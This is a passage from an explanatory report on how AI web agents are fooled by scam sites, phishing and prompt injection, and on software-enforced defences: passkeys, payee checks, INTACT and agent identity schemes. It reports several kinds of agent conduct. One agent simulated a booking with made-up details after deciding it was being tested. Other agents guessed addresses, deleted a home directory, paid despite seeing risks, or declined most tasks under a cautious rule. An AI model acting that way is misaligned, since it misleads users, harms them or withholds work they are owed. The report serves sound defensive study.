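Agents were deceived more often in tasks that asked for money and on sites with a plausible domain under their own brand. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and an *odds ratio* divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another. The odds ratio was 9.88 for tasks that asked for money (95% interval 4.39 to 22.22) and 2.36 for sites with such a domain (1.57 to 3.54). If an agent were deceived in 3% of tasks that didn't ask for money, a ratio of 9.88 would imply about 23% for tasks that did. These associations don't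 prove that the request for money or the domain caused the deception, but the sites that fooled the most models looked like ordinary businesses asking for ordinary payments.

In ScamWorld, agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The second kind of request succeeded far more often in CredLeakBench, probably because a false page there usually looks the same as the genuine one except for its address, while ScamWorld's pages contain evidence of the scam in their text. Hiding the address made little difference in ScamWorld, and only 3.2% of the agents' warnings relied on the address alone.

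ScamWorld therefore measures how well agents judge an offer more than how well they check a name. If a thief copied Acme's billing page and changed only the account number, an agent would have very little to judge in the text.

The agents were also better at spotting signs of fraud than at explaining how it worked. When Wu and colleagues asked them directly whether sites were scams, every model pointed to fake reviews, seals or similar signals on nearly all the scam sites. But the models identified how the site took money, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to pay, on only 33% to 51% of the scam sites, depending on the model.

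#### Agents that suspect a test

Some agents wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 70% of its runs. This could bias the results either way, since an agent may be more careful if it expects someone to grade it, or less careful if it thinks the money isn't real.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, gives an example of the second. An agent that couldn't open a flight-booking site decided that it was in a test environment and simulated the booking with made-up details. In ScamWorld, however, telling three of the models that payments were real and irreversible had almost no net effect. It changed 77 runs from deceived to warning and 61 from warning to deceived.

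Removing every run in which the agent mentioned an evaluation changed no model's rates by more than eight percentage points. The main finding still holds after a change of that size, but the ranking of the models might not, because four of the six have rates between 18% and 26%. An agent may also suspect a test without writing it down.

### Commercial browser agents

Most of these experiments connect a model to a simple set of tools. Commercial products add their own instructions, filters and approval steps, so their failure rates could be higher or lower.

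*Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes tests of AI browsers on a fake Walmart shop and a real phishing page for Wells Fargo. According to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*, Perplexity's Comet browser bought an Apple Watch from the fake shop even though the shop's logo and address were wrong, and entered a bank username and password on the phishing page. Tom's Guide's *AI browsers can’t tell legitimate websites from malicious ones* adds that Comet usually completed the watch purchase, but sometimes refused or asked the user to finish it.

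iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports a different result from its reporters' own trial, in which Comet filled a shopping cart but would not enter payment details. The difference may come from a change in the product or from ordinary variation between runs.

Another security company, LayerX, found that Comet and a rival called Genspark let through more than 90% of the malicious pages LayerX tested. This mainly measures the filters that browsers use to block known bad sites, so it is weak evidence about an agent's judgement.

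Approval steps also differ between products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, whereas Comet proceeds on its own once started. The Index found no documented third-party testing of Comet. If a product asks the user before every payment, the harm depends partly on how the user responds, which neither CredLeakBench nor ScamWorld measures.

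Other features of the experiments limit how well they predict the behavior of deployed agents. Half of CredLeakBench's login pages are fake, while a real user may meet a fake page once in thousands of visits. ScamWorld places the agent directly on the site, so it leaves out the search engine or email that would have led there and any filter that might have blocked the site. Neither benchmark includes the strongest models now available, and ScamWorld has no human comparison. Real thieves can also test a page against a popular agent and revise it until it fools the agent.

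The software around the model is unlikely to explain everything, though. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested twelve models with three sets of agent software. Agents gave private data to malicious sites that used no hidden instructions or manipulative design, even when told not to share it.

### Wrong targets without an attacker

An agent can also act on the wrong person, file or account when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a launch when the address book contained several people called Alex. The agents always chose the right tool, but when they had to act without asking questions, they used it on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs.

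Error rates for different kinds of task varied widely around that average. With the simplest method, the agents picked the wrong target in 20% of the runs where people or things shared a name, and in none of those involving similar customer accounts or versions of a document. They failed every time on tasks that depended on dates, typically by moving the wrong launch-related meeting. They also failed every time the request was truly ambiguous, but the researchers counted any action on those requests as wrong. Those two groups contain about 13 of the 60 tasks and account for roughly five sixths of the errors. The 26% therefore depends on the choice of tasks and can't be used as an estimate for office work in general.

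The researchers then instructed the agents to act only if one candidate was clearly better supported than the others. The agents stopped choosing wrong targets, but the share of runs they completed correctly fell from 74% to 31.7%. They declined to act in the other 68.3%, although a guess would have been wrong in only 26% of runs. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no needless questions, but they looked for them only in tasks that had a single plausible target. If every stop where a guess would have been right is counted as needless, the figure is about 42% of runs.

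Guessing is riskier when the agent makes up the target. In one task from Baek and colleagues, agents had to email new employees and could have looked up the addresses in a database. In a few runs they guessed instead, using angsana.com six times and two other wrong domains once each. The correct domain was angsanacapital.com. An email to a guessed address bounces if the address doesn't exist, but if the address belongs to a stranger, the stranger receives the message.

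Similar mistakes happen outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 130, the model's action didn't match what the user wanted. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" normally stands for that directory in a command shell. Such reports show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does because nobody counts the files that agents handle correctly.

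### Whether agents fail to notice or fail to act

Most of these failures weren't for lack of ability to recognise a false party. The exceptions are those of the two small open models in CredLeakBench, which often leaked credentials even when they had the official domains. When the six models in ScamWorld were asked directly whether a site was legitimate, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them, and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the legitimate ones. The question itself invites suspicion, so this doesn't prove that they had recognised the fraud while working.

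A second explanation is that agents notice the problem and go ahead anyway. In 220 (45%) of the 492 ScamWorld runs in which the agent was deceived, it named a specific risk before the final step. One agent questioned a rental deposit to a private owner, then paid it. Deceived agents that expressed concern usually said they continued because of the user's request. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

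Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, found something similar on 91 fake sites. They gave four models a person's card details, password and US social security number. Even when told to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe, the agents gave away critical data in 49.4% of sessions. They did so less often when they had called the site suspicious, in 35.9% of those sessions compared with about 66% of the others (calculated from the reported 30.2-point difference).

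Roy and colleagues also report no leaks on ten honest sites that asked for the same data. This result is hard to interpret because it depends on what they counted as a leak. If they counted only data sent to attackers, the count for honest sites is always zero. If the agents did withhold the data, they failed to do legitimate work.

Some agents noticed the deception too late. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 typed a real password into a look-alike of the company's document site, then correctly explained why the address was false. After the researchers added 1,200 words of security guidance, including advice to read a domain from right to left before opening a link, it flagged the link without clicking. Critical failures across eight models and all runs fell from 287 to 10. 1Password sells a password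 manager and wrote both the test and the guidance, and Meller does not report how often the agents refused needlessly.

Neither explanation covers the other 55% of deceived runs in ScamWorld, where the agent could have recognised the scam but named no specific risk. For three of the models, Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the request saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. The agent then gave a warning in 130 of the 132 deceived runs where it had previously named a risk, and in 146 of the 155 where it had not. The sentence helped both groups almost equally, which suggests that agents can recognise scams but often don't use that ability, or don't act on the result, unless the user asks them to check.

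With the warning, the three models failed to complete just five of 159 legitimate tasks. On payment tasks, it cut deception from 34% to 2%. But if only one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the warning would prevent about 0.3 frauds per 1,000 payments and hold up about 31 honest ones, or roughly 100 for each fraud prevented.

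## Checks enforced by software instead of judgement

The ScamWorld agents that were warned about scams could still pay after deciding that a site looked wrong. The warning was an *advisory check*, because its result goes to a person or model who may proceed anyway. With an *enforced check*, software blocks the action unless the check succeeds, and whoever is trying to act can't override it. For example, a check is advisory if an agent's instructions tell it to compare an account number with a list before paying, but enforced if the payment program makes the comparison and won't send money to an account that isn't on the list.

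Browser makers have used both, and researchers have measured how people respond to the advisory ones.

### Certificate warnings

When a certificate fails the browser's checks, the browser usually shows a warning with a way to continue. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, asked 100 people in a laboratory to look up information on their bank's website and a university library's, and showed them such a warning. Most of them continued:

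| Browser | Continued to the bank | Continued to the library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary life. When another team repeated the experiment, 46% of its participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

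Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by recording what people did on their own computers. Their data covers 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in the early summer of 2013. The table gives the share that people clicked through:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |
| Known phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
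| Known malware site | 7.2% | 23.2% |

Phishing and malware warnings are nearly always right, and people heeded most of them. Certificate errors, however, often have harmless causes. *Improving SSL warnings* lists wrong clocks, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. The browser usually can't distinguish these from an attack, so it shows the same warning for both. Many of the people who continued past a certificate warning were therefore right to, and the 70.2% click-through rate isn't the share of attacks that succeeded.

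Part of the gap between the browsers exists because Firefox remembered a user's exceptions and Chrome didn't, so Chrome repeated the warning on each visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

The study also found signs of *warning fatigue*, where people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Chrome users continued past the most common certificate error 81.8% of the time and past expired certificates 57.4% of the time, and they spent less time on the common one. Explanations and extra steps made little difference. People clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and about 85% of those who reached Firefox's final confirmation box continued.

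### Errors that nobody can skip

A website can ask browsers to remove the choice. Hodges, Jackson and Barth (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, define a line that a site adds to its replies, such as

`Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=7776000`

For the next 90 days, the browser changes every unencrypted link to that site into an encrypted one and ends the connection if it finds anything wrong with the certificate. The standard calls this "no user recourse", because the user can only wait and try again.

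A browser that has never visited a site hasn't received its instruction, so browser makers also ship a list of sites that have asked for this treatment. By 2013, this list and Chrome's built-in keys had made 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings impossible to skip, compared with 1% in Firefox.

HSTS can lock visitors out, as key pinning did, but the owner can end the lockout by installing any valid certificate. It also covers the cue that agents missed most often in the password-vault experiments, a correct domain without HTTPS. But it doesn't protect an agent using a tool that doesn't implement it. Hodges and colleagues also state that HSTS is not a defence against phishing. The thief at acme-billing.example has a valid certificate and can turn on HSTS himself.

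For sites that haven't asked for HSTS, Chrome's approach is still advisory. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users before opening any public site without encryption. To keep the warnings rare, Chrome doesn't repeat the question for sites the user visits regularly, and it leaves out private addresses such as those of home routers, which can't easily get certificates. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

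### How many alarms are right

The usefulness of a warning depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Suppose a check catches 95% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Of 100,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

P = 95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

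There are about 21 false alarms for each true one, so about 4.5% of alarms are real fraud. Catching every fraud would raise that share only to 4.8%. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% of honest payments would raise it to 49%.

A person who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row will probably dismiss the next alarm too. If users overrode 70% of true and false alarms alike, a check that detects 95 out of 100 frauds would stop only about 28 of them.

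An agent doesn't tire in this way. A new run normally has no memory of yesterday's alarms, and a program can treat the thousandth exactly like the first. But only 4.5% of the alarms are real, whoever reads them. An agent that reasons well will conclude that any given alarm is probably false, and a thief can reinforce that conclusion with a plausible explanation. If the agent refuses every flagged payment, it blocks 21 honest ones for each fraud. If it asks the user each time, the user gets tired instead.

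The agent should weigh the cost of another check against the expected loss from paying without one. For a flagged invoice of £4,800, the expected loss is 4.5% of that amount, or £216, and a phone call to the supplier costs much less. For a £40 order, the expected loss is £1.80, so the call isn't worth making, although a thief who learned this could send many small invoices.

A check with almost no false alarms is better still, and exact comparison with a stored record can come close. In the earlier example of a firm with 50 suppliers, comparing account numbers produced six alarms a year, one of which was a fraud.

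### Passkeys

Passkeys are the clearest success of this approach. A passkey is a key pair that replaces a password and works only with the site the user created it for, a property called *origin binding*. An *origin* is the part of a web address that identifies the site: the scheme (such as https), the host name and the port. The current standard, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), calls the device or program that holds the private key an *authenticator*, which may be a phone, a laptop's security chip or a USB key.

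Suppose the user has an account with Acme for viewing her orders. She creates a passkey like this:

1. She logs in to acme.example in the old way. The site sends her browser a random challenge and the site name it wants to use, "acme.example".
2. The browser checks that name against the address it is actually connected to.
3. The authenticator asks for her consent, for example by fingerprint. It then generates a key pair and stores the private key under "acme.example".
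4. The site stores the public key with her account.

The next login goes as follows:

1. The site sends a new challenge.
2. The browser writes the challenge and the page's real origin into a short record.
3. The authenticator looks for a key stored under the site's name, asks for consent, and signs a hash of the name together with a hash of the browser's record.
4. The site verifies the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge and the origin are correct.

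With a passkey, the user never has to judge the address. Suppose she follows a link to a thief's page at acme-billing.example and believes it is genuine. If the page requests her passkey for acme.example, the browser blocks the request because the page is on another domain. If it requests a passkey for acme-billing.example, the authenticator has none. The thief can't talk her into reading the key out over the phone either, because the authenticator doesn't show it to her. A password or a six-digit code from a text message lacks this protection, because she can type it into the thief's page and he can pass it to the real site within seconds.

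The rule of one site per key has one exception. The 2026 version of WebAuthn lets a limited set of related domains share a credential, according to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. This helps companies with several domains, as long as they control the list of domains.

Passkeys leave several gaps:

- If the user first registers at acme-billing.example, her passkey will work perfectly there. Origin binding keeps her tied to the site she started with, right or wrong.
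- If Acme still accepts a password, the thief's page can say that passkeys are out of order and ask for the password.
- A hijacker who controls acme.example and has a certificate for it has the right origin. He can pass the real site's challenge to the user and her signature back.
- A passkey proves the user's identity to the site. It doesn't stop her from typing a card number into a false page, or paying an account number that she found there.

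The standard requires the user's consent for each operation, so an agent working overnight would have to wait for someone's fingerprint. Its operator could give it a software authenticator that consents automatically, but the binding would then hold only if the agent could not access the private key or tamper with the browser. An agent that can read the key from a file and write its own code could sign a record containing any origin, including one that a thief suggested.

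### Passwords, payees and mandates

Password managers have long offered passwords only on the sites where their users saved them. An agent's operator can make a similar rule compulsory by having the agent ask a separate program to log in. That program reads the address from the browser and fills in the password only if the address exactly matches the stored one. Because the program fills in the password itself, the model never has it and can't give it away.

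Ahmed and colleagues left the model to compare each site's domain with the official one, and every model leaked to some false sites even when it had the official domains. In the inbox test, they also instructed agents to release information only to trusted destinations. Compared with no guidance, this instruction cut GPT-5.6-luna's leaks by 31.3 percentage points and raised the share of genuine requests it completed by 46.9 points. It cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's leaks by 10.5 points but lowered its completion of genuine requests by 56.3 points. A program that released passwords only to the official domain over valid HTTPS would have released none to the false sites tested, whichever model was used.

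That rule works for passwords because each one belongs to a known site. A card number is meant for many shops, including new ones, so software can't decide where it may go by checking a single stored address.

For payments, software can enforce a list of approved recipients. The agent can pay only accounts on the list, and only a person can add one. The restriction must apply to every way the agent can send money. If the agent also has the login to the firm's online bank, it can bypass the list by paying from there.

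A *payment mandate* makes the limits portable. It is a signed statement of what the user allows, which a bank or payment service can verify before moving money. For Acme it might contain

- the payee's legal name and account number;
- a limit of £5,000 per invoice;
- an expiry date;
- the user's signature over all of these.

Payment companies are now building mandates for agents. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar names Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as early contributions. Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, argues that every agent needs a verifiable identity, a defined scope of authority, and a person who can withdraw that authority.

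Those three requirements mainly protect the shop and the bank, by showing that the agent is acting for a real customer. They protect the customer from a false shop only if the mandate's scope names the payee. A mandate for "office supplies, up to £5,000" would let an agent pay the thief at acme-billing.example, and the valid signature would prove that the user had authorised it. Naming the payee is easy for a regular supplier but impossible when the user wants the agent to find the cheapest shop, so in that case the mandate can only limit the loss.

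#### Bank checks on the payee's name

For most of the history of electronic payments, a bank transfer went to whatever account number the payer entered, and the banks ignored the name. The largest British banks began to offer Confirmation of Payee in 2020, and most others followed. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since October 2025. Before the payment leaves, the payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares them with its own records. The payer then sees one of four results:

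| Result | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Match | The account is in that name |
| Close match | The names differ slightly, and the payer sees the name on the account |
| No match | The account is in another name |
| Unavailable | The banks couldn't complete the check |

These services check whether a bank account belongs to the named company, which certificates and DNSSEC don't check. If a thief changes the account number on Acme's invoice to his own, the result will be "no match" unless his account is in Acme's name. He can still register a company with a similar name, much as Ian Carroll did with "Stripe, Inc", and open an account for it. The EU's rules also allow the check to use an identifier such as an LEI or tax number where both sides support it, which would expose the second company.

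A bank's check of the payee's name is advisory, because the payer can usually continue after a mismatch. Many honest businesses trade under one name and bank under another, which causes false alarms, and thieves tell their victims to expect a mismatch and ignore it. In the EU, businesses that send payments in batches can opt out. It is hard to say how much fraud the checks prevent. British losses to bank-transfer scams rose in 2021, the year after the largest banks started checking names, and later fell, but the pandemic and new refund rules also affected the totals.

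An agent's payment program could turn the advice into a rule by holding every payment unless the name check returns a match. False alarms are easier to manage with a regular supplier, because once a person has confirmed that Acme banks as "AT Trading Ltd", the program can store that name and submit it every time.

### A browser agent with the controls outside the model

The same principle can apply to everything an agent does on a web page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, proposes a system called INTACT, which defends against *prompt injection*, where text on a page gives the agent instructions that its user never gave. Web pages contain advertisements, widgets and other material from third parties, and an agent typically reads all of it as one text. INTACT separates it again:

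1. As the page loads, added code records which company's script created or changed each element. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's ordinary records attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.
2. The system labels each element with what it can do. A link can open a page, for instance, and a plain paragraph can't do anything.
3. The model considers one element at a time. It receives the user's request, that element and a log of earlier steps, but no text from other elements.
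4. Ordinary code carries out the model's decision only if that element allows the action. It asks the user before acting on any third-party element.

When the model reads a note in an advertisement that tells the agent to click "Transfer", it can act only on the note. The note contains nothing to click, so the instruction has no effect.

Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages, inserting one attack into each and instructing the model to obey it, to simulate an agent that has been completely fooled. Attacks succeeded on 73.1% of pages with a conventional agent. With INTACT, 12.8% led to a proposed action, and each of those would at most have produced a request for the user's consent. Nearly all of these attacks were instructions to use the attacker's own button or text field.

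The drawbacks are moderate except for the added planning time. Planning a task took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5, though Iqbal estimates that running the steps in parallel would reduce this to 12.5. On 3.7% of tasks, only the conventional agent's plan was judged suitable. This figure is rough, because the same model made and judged the plans, and nobody carried them out. The agent also can't compare values in different parts of a page, which it would need to do to find the cheapest flight.

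On pages without an attack, 112 of the 1,091 tasks (about 10%) needed consent, mostly for cookie notices and the site's own secondary domains. If one page in 1,000 carried an attack like these, only about one consent request in 800 would come from an attack. INTACT greatly reduces the number of consent requests, but the user would still have good reason to click "yes" without reading, unless the request made the danger clear.

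INTACT also assumes that the site is honest. At acme-billing.example, the thief owns the site, so the account number counts as the site's own content and the agent may use it freely. INTACT would help at the real acme.example if a third party's advertisement there contained an instruction to pay a different account.

### Where no trusted list exists

Software can enforce a check only when it has something definite to check against. A program can compare an account number with a stored one, but it can't find a reliable plumber, or work out which Acme the user means if she has bought from two companies with that name. Iqbal leaves such questions to the model or the user, because a web page doesn't contain the answers. A firm that allowed payments only to known accounts could never take on a new supplier. Its staff would soon find a way around the rule, perhaps by paying new suppliers by hand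 with no check.

Models can detect problems that fixed checks miss. When asked directly, the ScamWorld models recognised nearly all the scam sites, including ones no stored list would have covered. A model might also catch an invoice for goods the firm never buys, even if its account number is correct.

The safest way to use the model's judgement is to let it stop a payment but never release one. If a thief tricks the model into missing a fraudulent payment, the checks enforced by software still apply. If the model wrongly flags an honest payment, that payment is delayed. A model that wrongly flags 2% of honest invoices would hold up about one a month for a firm that pays 50 a month, and someone would have to deal with it.

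For a first payment, the model can gather evidence such as the company's registration number, the age of its domain and a phone number from an official register. A person then calls the phone number to confirm the account. This takes time but is needed only once per supplier.

### A check for the Acme payment

The user's firm keeps a record for each supplier in a payment program that the agent can read but not change. Acme's record holds its registration number, its bank account, the exact name on that account and a phone number from the original contract. The bank login belongs to the payment program, and the agent has no other way to send money. When the user types "pay the Acme invoice", this happens:

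1. The agent finds the invoice and proposes a payment. It gives the supplier's record, the invoice number and the amount. It has no field in which to enter an account number.
2. The program takes the account from the record and compares it with the one on the invoice. If they differ, it holds the payment.
3. It compares the amount with the order and the supplier's limit, and checks that the firm hasn't already paid this invoice.
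4. It submits the stored name and account to the bank's name check, and continues only after a match. If the service is unavailable, it tries again later.
5. The agent reviews the invoice for anything unusual. It can hold the payment at this point but can't skip the earlier steps.
6. The program pays.

If the program holds a payment, an employee calls the phone number in the record, never one from the invoice or a recent email. Changes to the record require the same call, and large changes also require a second employee.

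| What goes wrong | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The agent picks Acme Catering's record for an invoice from Acme Tools | The account numbers differ, so the program holds the payment |
| A thief sends an invoice from acme-billing.example with his own account | The program holds the payment for the same reason |
| A thief hijacks acme.example or gets a false certificate for it | No effect, because a repeat payment doesn't use the website |
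| A thief sends a false invoice with Acme's real account | The program holds the payment if no order matches. Otherwise Acme gets the money and can return it |
| Someone at Acme's phone number is working with the thief | The employee approves the false account |
| A thief posed as Acme when the firm created the record | Every check succeeds and the thief gets the money |

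## Proposals for naming and certifying agents

A stored supplier record can't help with the first payment, because nobody has filled it in yet. Acme may soon have an agent that issues invoices, and the user's agent could ask it for the account number, but anyone can set up an agent and call it Acme. Engineers have proposed many systems for naming and certifying agents, and a few parts of them are already in use.

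### What stays the same overnight

Suppose Acme's invoicing agent runs at billing.acme.example. On Monday an auditor approves it. That night Acme moves it to a different language model and rewrites its instructions. On Tuesday it answers at the same address with the same valid certificate. Whether it is still the same agent depends on what its name stands for:

| What the name stands for | Same on Tuesday? | Who needs to know |
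| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator, Acme | Yes | Someone paying Acme or holding it to a contract |
| The software version, including its instructions | No | Someone relying on Monday's audit |
| The model | No | Someone who has tested how that model behaves |
| The running instance | No, because Acme restarted it | Someone tracing one particular action |

A web certificate covers only the domain, so it stays valid when the agent behind that domain changes. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case and proposes giving every version of an agent its own name and certificate.

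*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes putting more information in the certificate. The certificate would name the agent's model family and version, with an optional hash of its code, and would normally last one hour. It would also contain a trust score from 0 to 100, which falls over time unless the agent keeps performing well. A company could set a minimum score and turn away any agent that falls below it.

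In both designs, Acme has to report the change. If it doesn't, its old version stays registered in ANS. With APKI, each organisation normally runs the CA that certifies its own agents, so Acme's CA could keep issuing certificates every hour that name the old model. A thief's CA could give his own agent a score of 100, and other companies would have to decide whether to believe it.

A user who only wants to pay Acme can ignore the overnight version change, because the operator is the same. The version matters more if the user's agent is about to share confidential data with Acme's agent or let it negotiate.

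### Names based on domains

ANS builds on the domain names that companies already have. A *registration authority* checks each agent and records it. Acme would register its invoicing agent like this:

1. Acme submits the domain, a version number, at least one address where the agent answers, and a request for an identity certificate. It can add its LEI, the company identifier code, but doesn't have to.
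2. The registration authority tests that Acme controls the domain, using the same ACME protocol as web CAs.
3. It obtains two certificates. A public CA issues the *server certificate*, an ordinary web certificate for billing.acme.example. A private CA issues the *identity certificate*, for the name ans://v1.0.0.billing.acme.example.
4. It enters the registration in an append-only log.
5. It gives Acme the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which Acme publishes. One contains a hash of the server certificate and another points to the log entry.

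ANS needs two certificates because industry rules bar public CAs from putting "ans://" names in web certificates. Having two also lets Acme keep its server certificate and replace only the identity certificate when it releases version 1.1.0.

A client that contacts the agent can then choose how much to check:

| Level | What the client checks |
| --- | --- |
| Bronze | The server certificate, as in any web connection |
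| Silver | The same, plus the certificate's hash in the DNS, protected by DNSSEC |
| Gold | The same, plus the entry in the log |

The levels describe the client's checks, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent. Bronze requires only the checks that ordinary web software should already make. A client at Silver would detect a false certificate from a careless CA, unless the thief could also change Acme's DNS records.

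Silver and Gold both fail open. If Acme's domain has no DNSSEC, the client ignores the hash and relies on the ordinary certificate check. If the client can't reach the log, it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. A client handling payments could be stricter, but it would then reject every agent on an unsigned domain.

The design also seems to contain a mistake. Courtney and colleagues write that renewing a certificate requires no change to the DNS, but the DNS record holds a hash of the whole certificate, and that hash changes when a renewal changes the dates. Unless Acme updates the record at each renewal, Silver clients will see a mismatch. By 2029, Acme would have to update it at least every 47 days.

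#### The $50,000 invoice

The ANS proposal opens with an example much like the Acme payment. A company's payment agent receives an instruction to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, but an attacker has set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. Courtney and colleagues rightly point out that the certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain.

The basic ANS registration proves little more. The thief at acme-billing.example can pass the domain check, receive both certificates and get a log entry, and a client that runs every check will reach Gold. The log would show when he registered, which might make a careful client suspicious. The LEI would be more useful if somebody has verified it and the user's firm already has Acme's code on file. Courtney and colleagues leave judging an agent's record and reputation to separate scoring services.

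#### DNS-AID and a single record

DNS-AID (DNS for AI Discovery) focuses on finding and connecting to agents. According to Seethiraju and colleagues, it gives each agent a domain name that includes what the agent can do, and requires DNSSEC. One DNS record for that name contains the agent's address and pointers to more information. Another record contains the data for checking the key of the agent's server. DNS-AID has no registration authority that issues identity certificates for each version of an agent.

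Both ANS and DNS-AID make a client look things up in several places before it can connect. Seethiraju and colleagues would put everything in one DNS record, which the client could fetch in one round trip. They estimated its size from public data on web services and MCP servers:

| Part | Bytes |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's address | 108 |
| List of what it can do | 494 |
| Name of the protocol it uses | 7 |
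| DNSSEC signature data | 296 |
| Data for checking the server's certificate | 35 |
| DNS overhead | 86 |
| Total | 1,026 |

The record fits in a DNS reply, which should stay under 1,232 bytes to avoid being split on the way. The figures are deliberately cautious for most agents, but they allow only about 700 characters for capabilities. In the researchers' data, 5% of the servers with detectable tools needed more than 572 characters and 1% needed more than 1,918, so between 1% and 5% wouldn't fit in that space.

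Quantum-resistant signatures are a bigger problem because an ML-DSA-44 signature alone takes 2,420 bytes, nearly twice the limit. The client could still get the record over a slower connection, but would lose much of the speed that the design is meant to provide.

All four researchers work for Verisign, which runs the .com registry and would benefit if agents used domain names. Their best argument, which holds regardless of that interest, is that the DNS already works worldwide, companies own names in it, and DNSSEC can tie those names to keys. The user's firm may have acme.example written on its contract. But the researchers start measuring only after the client has chosen an agent, so their record doesn't help the client choose between acme.example and acme-billing.example.

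### Keys that serve as their own names

A domain is an awkward name for an agent that exists for two minutes. An office agent might create ten sub-agents to read ten invoices, then delete the sub-agents. The Agent Identity Protocol, described in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), lets such an agent use its public key as its name. The name is `aip:key:ed25519:` followed by the key. As with the key-based names that Zooko described in 2001, anyone can verify the sub-agent's signatures without a registry or CA, but the name doesn't show whose agent it is.

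The strongest argument for such names is that they cost nothing, work offline and don't depend on a registry that could take them away. But because the key is the name, Acme can't replace a lost or stolen key without changing its name.

Long-lived agents can therefore use a domain instead, as in aip:web:acme.example/billing. A document at that domain lists the agent's keys and is signed with one of them. Prakash writes that this signature would expose a forged document even if a thief controlled the domain, but this is true only for a client that already has the agent's real key. The thief could deceive a new client by listing his own key and signing the document with it.

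#### A chain from the user to a sub-agent

AIP also records who authorised whom. The authority travels in a token made of signed blocks. Each agent that passes on a task adds a block, which may narrow the permissions but never widen them. A chain for the Acme invoice might look like this (AIP itself counts budgets in US cents):

| Block | Signed by | Passes authority to | Permits | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
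| 0 | The user's system | Office agent | Reading mail, paying suppliers | £5,000, 30 minutes, two further delegations |
| 1 | Office agent | Accounts agent | Paying suppliers | £4,800 |
| 2 | Accounts agent | Sub-agent named by its key | Paying Acme's stored account | £4,800, five minutes |
| 3 | Sub-agent | Nobody | Nothing, because it only records the result | None |

When the sub-agent asks the payment program to send the money, it presents blocks 0 to 2. The program then

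1. gets the public key of the user's system and verifies block 0;
2. verifies the signatures on blocks 1 and 2;
3. checks that neither block permits more than the one before it;
4. checks the number of delegations, the expiry times and the payment requested.

If the accounts agent had written £48,000 in block 2, the check would have failed at step 3. If the sub-agent tried to create a helper with the same authority, the check would fail at step 4. Blocks 1 and 2 must also include a reason, such as "Acme invoice for March". An auditor can later read these reasons to see why each agent passed the task on, though an agent could write a false one.

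The £4,800 limit applies to the token, and AIP doesn't keep a running total. If the sub-agent presents the token twice within five minutes, both payments could go through. Prakash leaves this to the software that runs the agents, so the payment program has to check whether the firm has already paid the invoice. Block 3 is only the sub-agent's own report, unless another party checks the result and signs too.

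APKI records delegation by putting a hash of the parent agent's certificate into the child's. An online CA has to issue each child certificate and enforce the child's narrower permissions. AIP agents can delegate without contacting anyone, but nobody can easily cancel a token once an agent has passed it on, so Prakash relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour.

Prakash tested AIP against six attacks, each repeated 100 times, and it rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped 67%, and a system with no authentication stopped none. The repetition adds little evidence, because software that checks signatures by fixed rules should give the same answer each time. Two of the six attacks broke rules that ordinary tokens don't have, the limit on delegations and the compulsory reason, so the ordinary token could not have stopped them. The experiment therefore shows that Prakash's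 software enforces its own rules. The checks also took little time, accounting for 2.35 milliseconds of a 2.75-second task in a trial with a language model.

### New indexes

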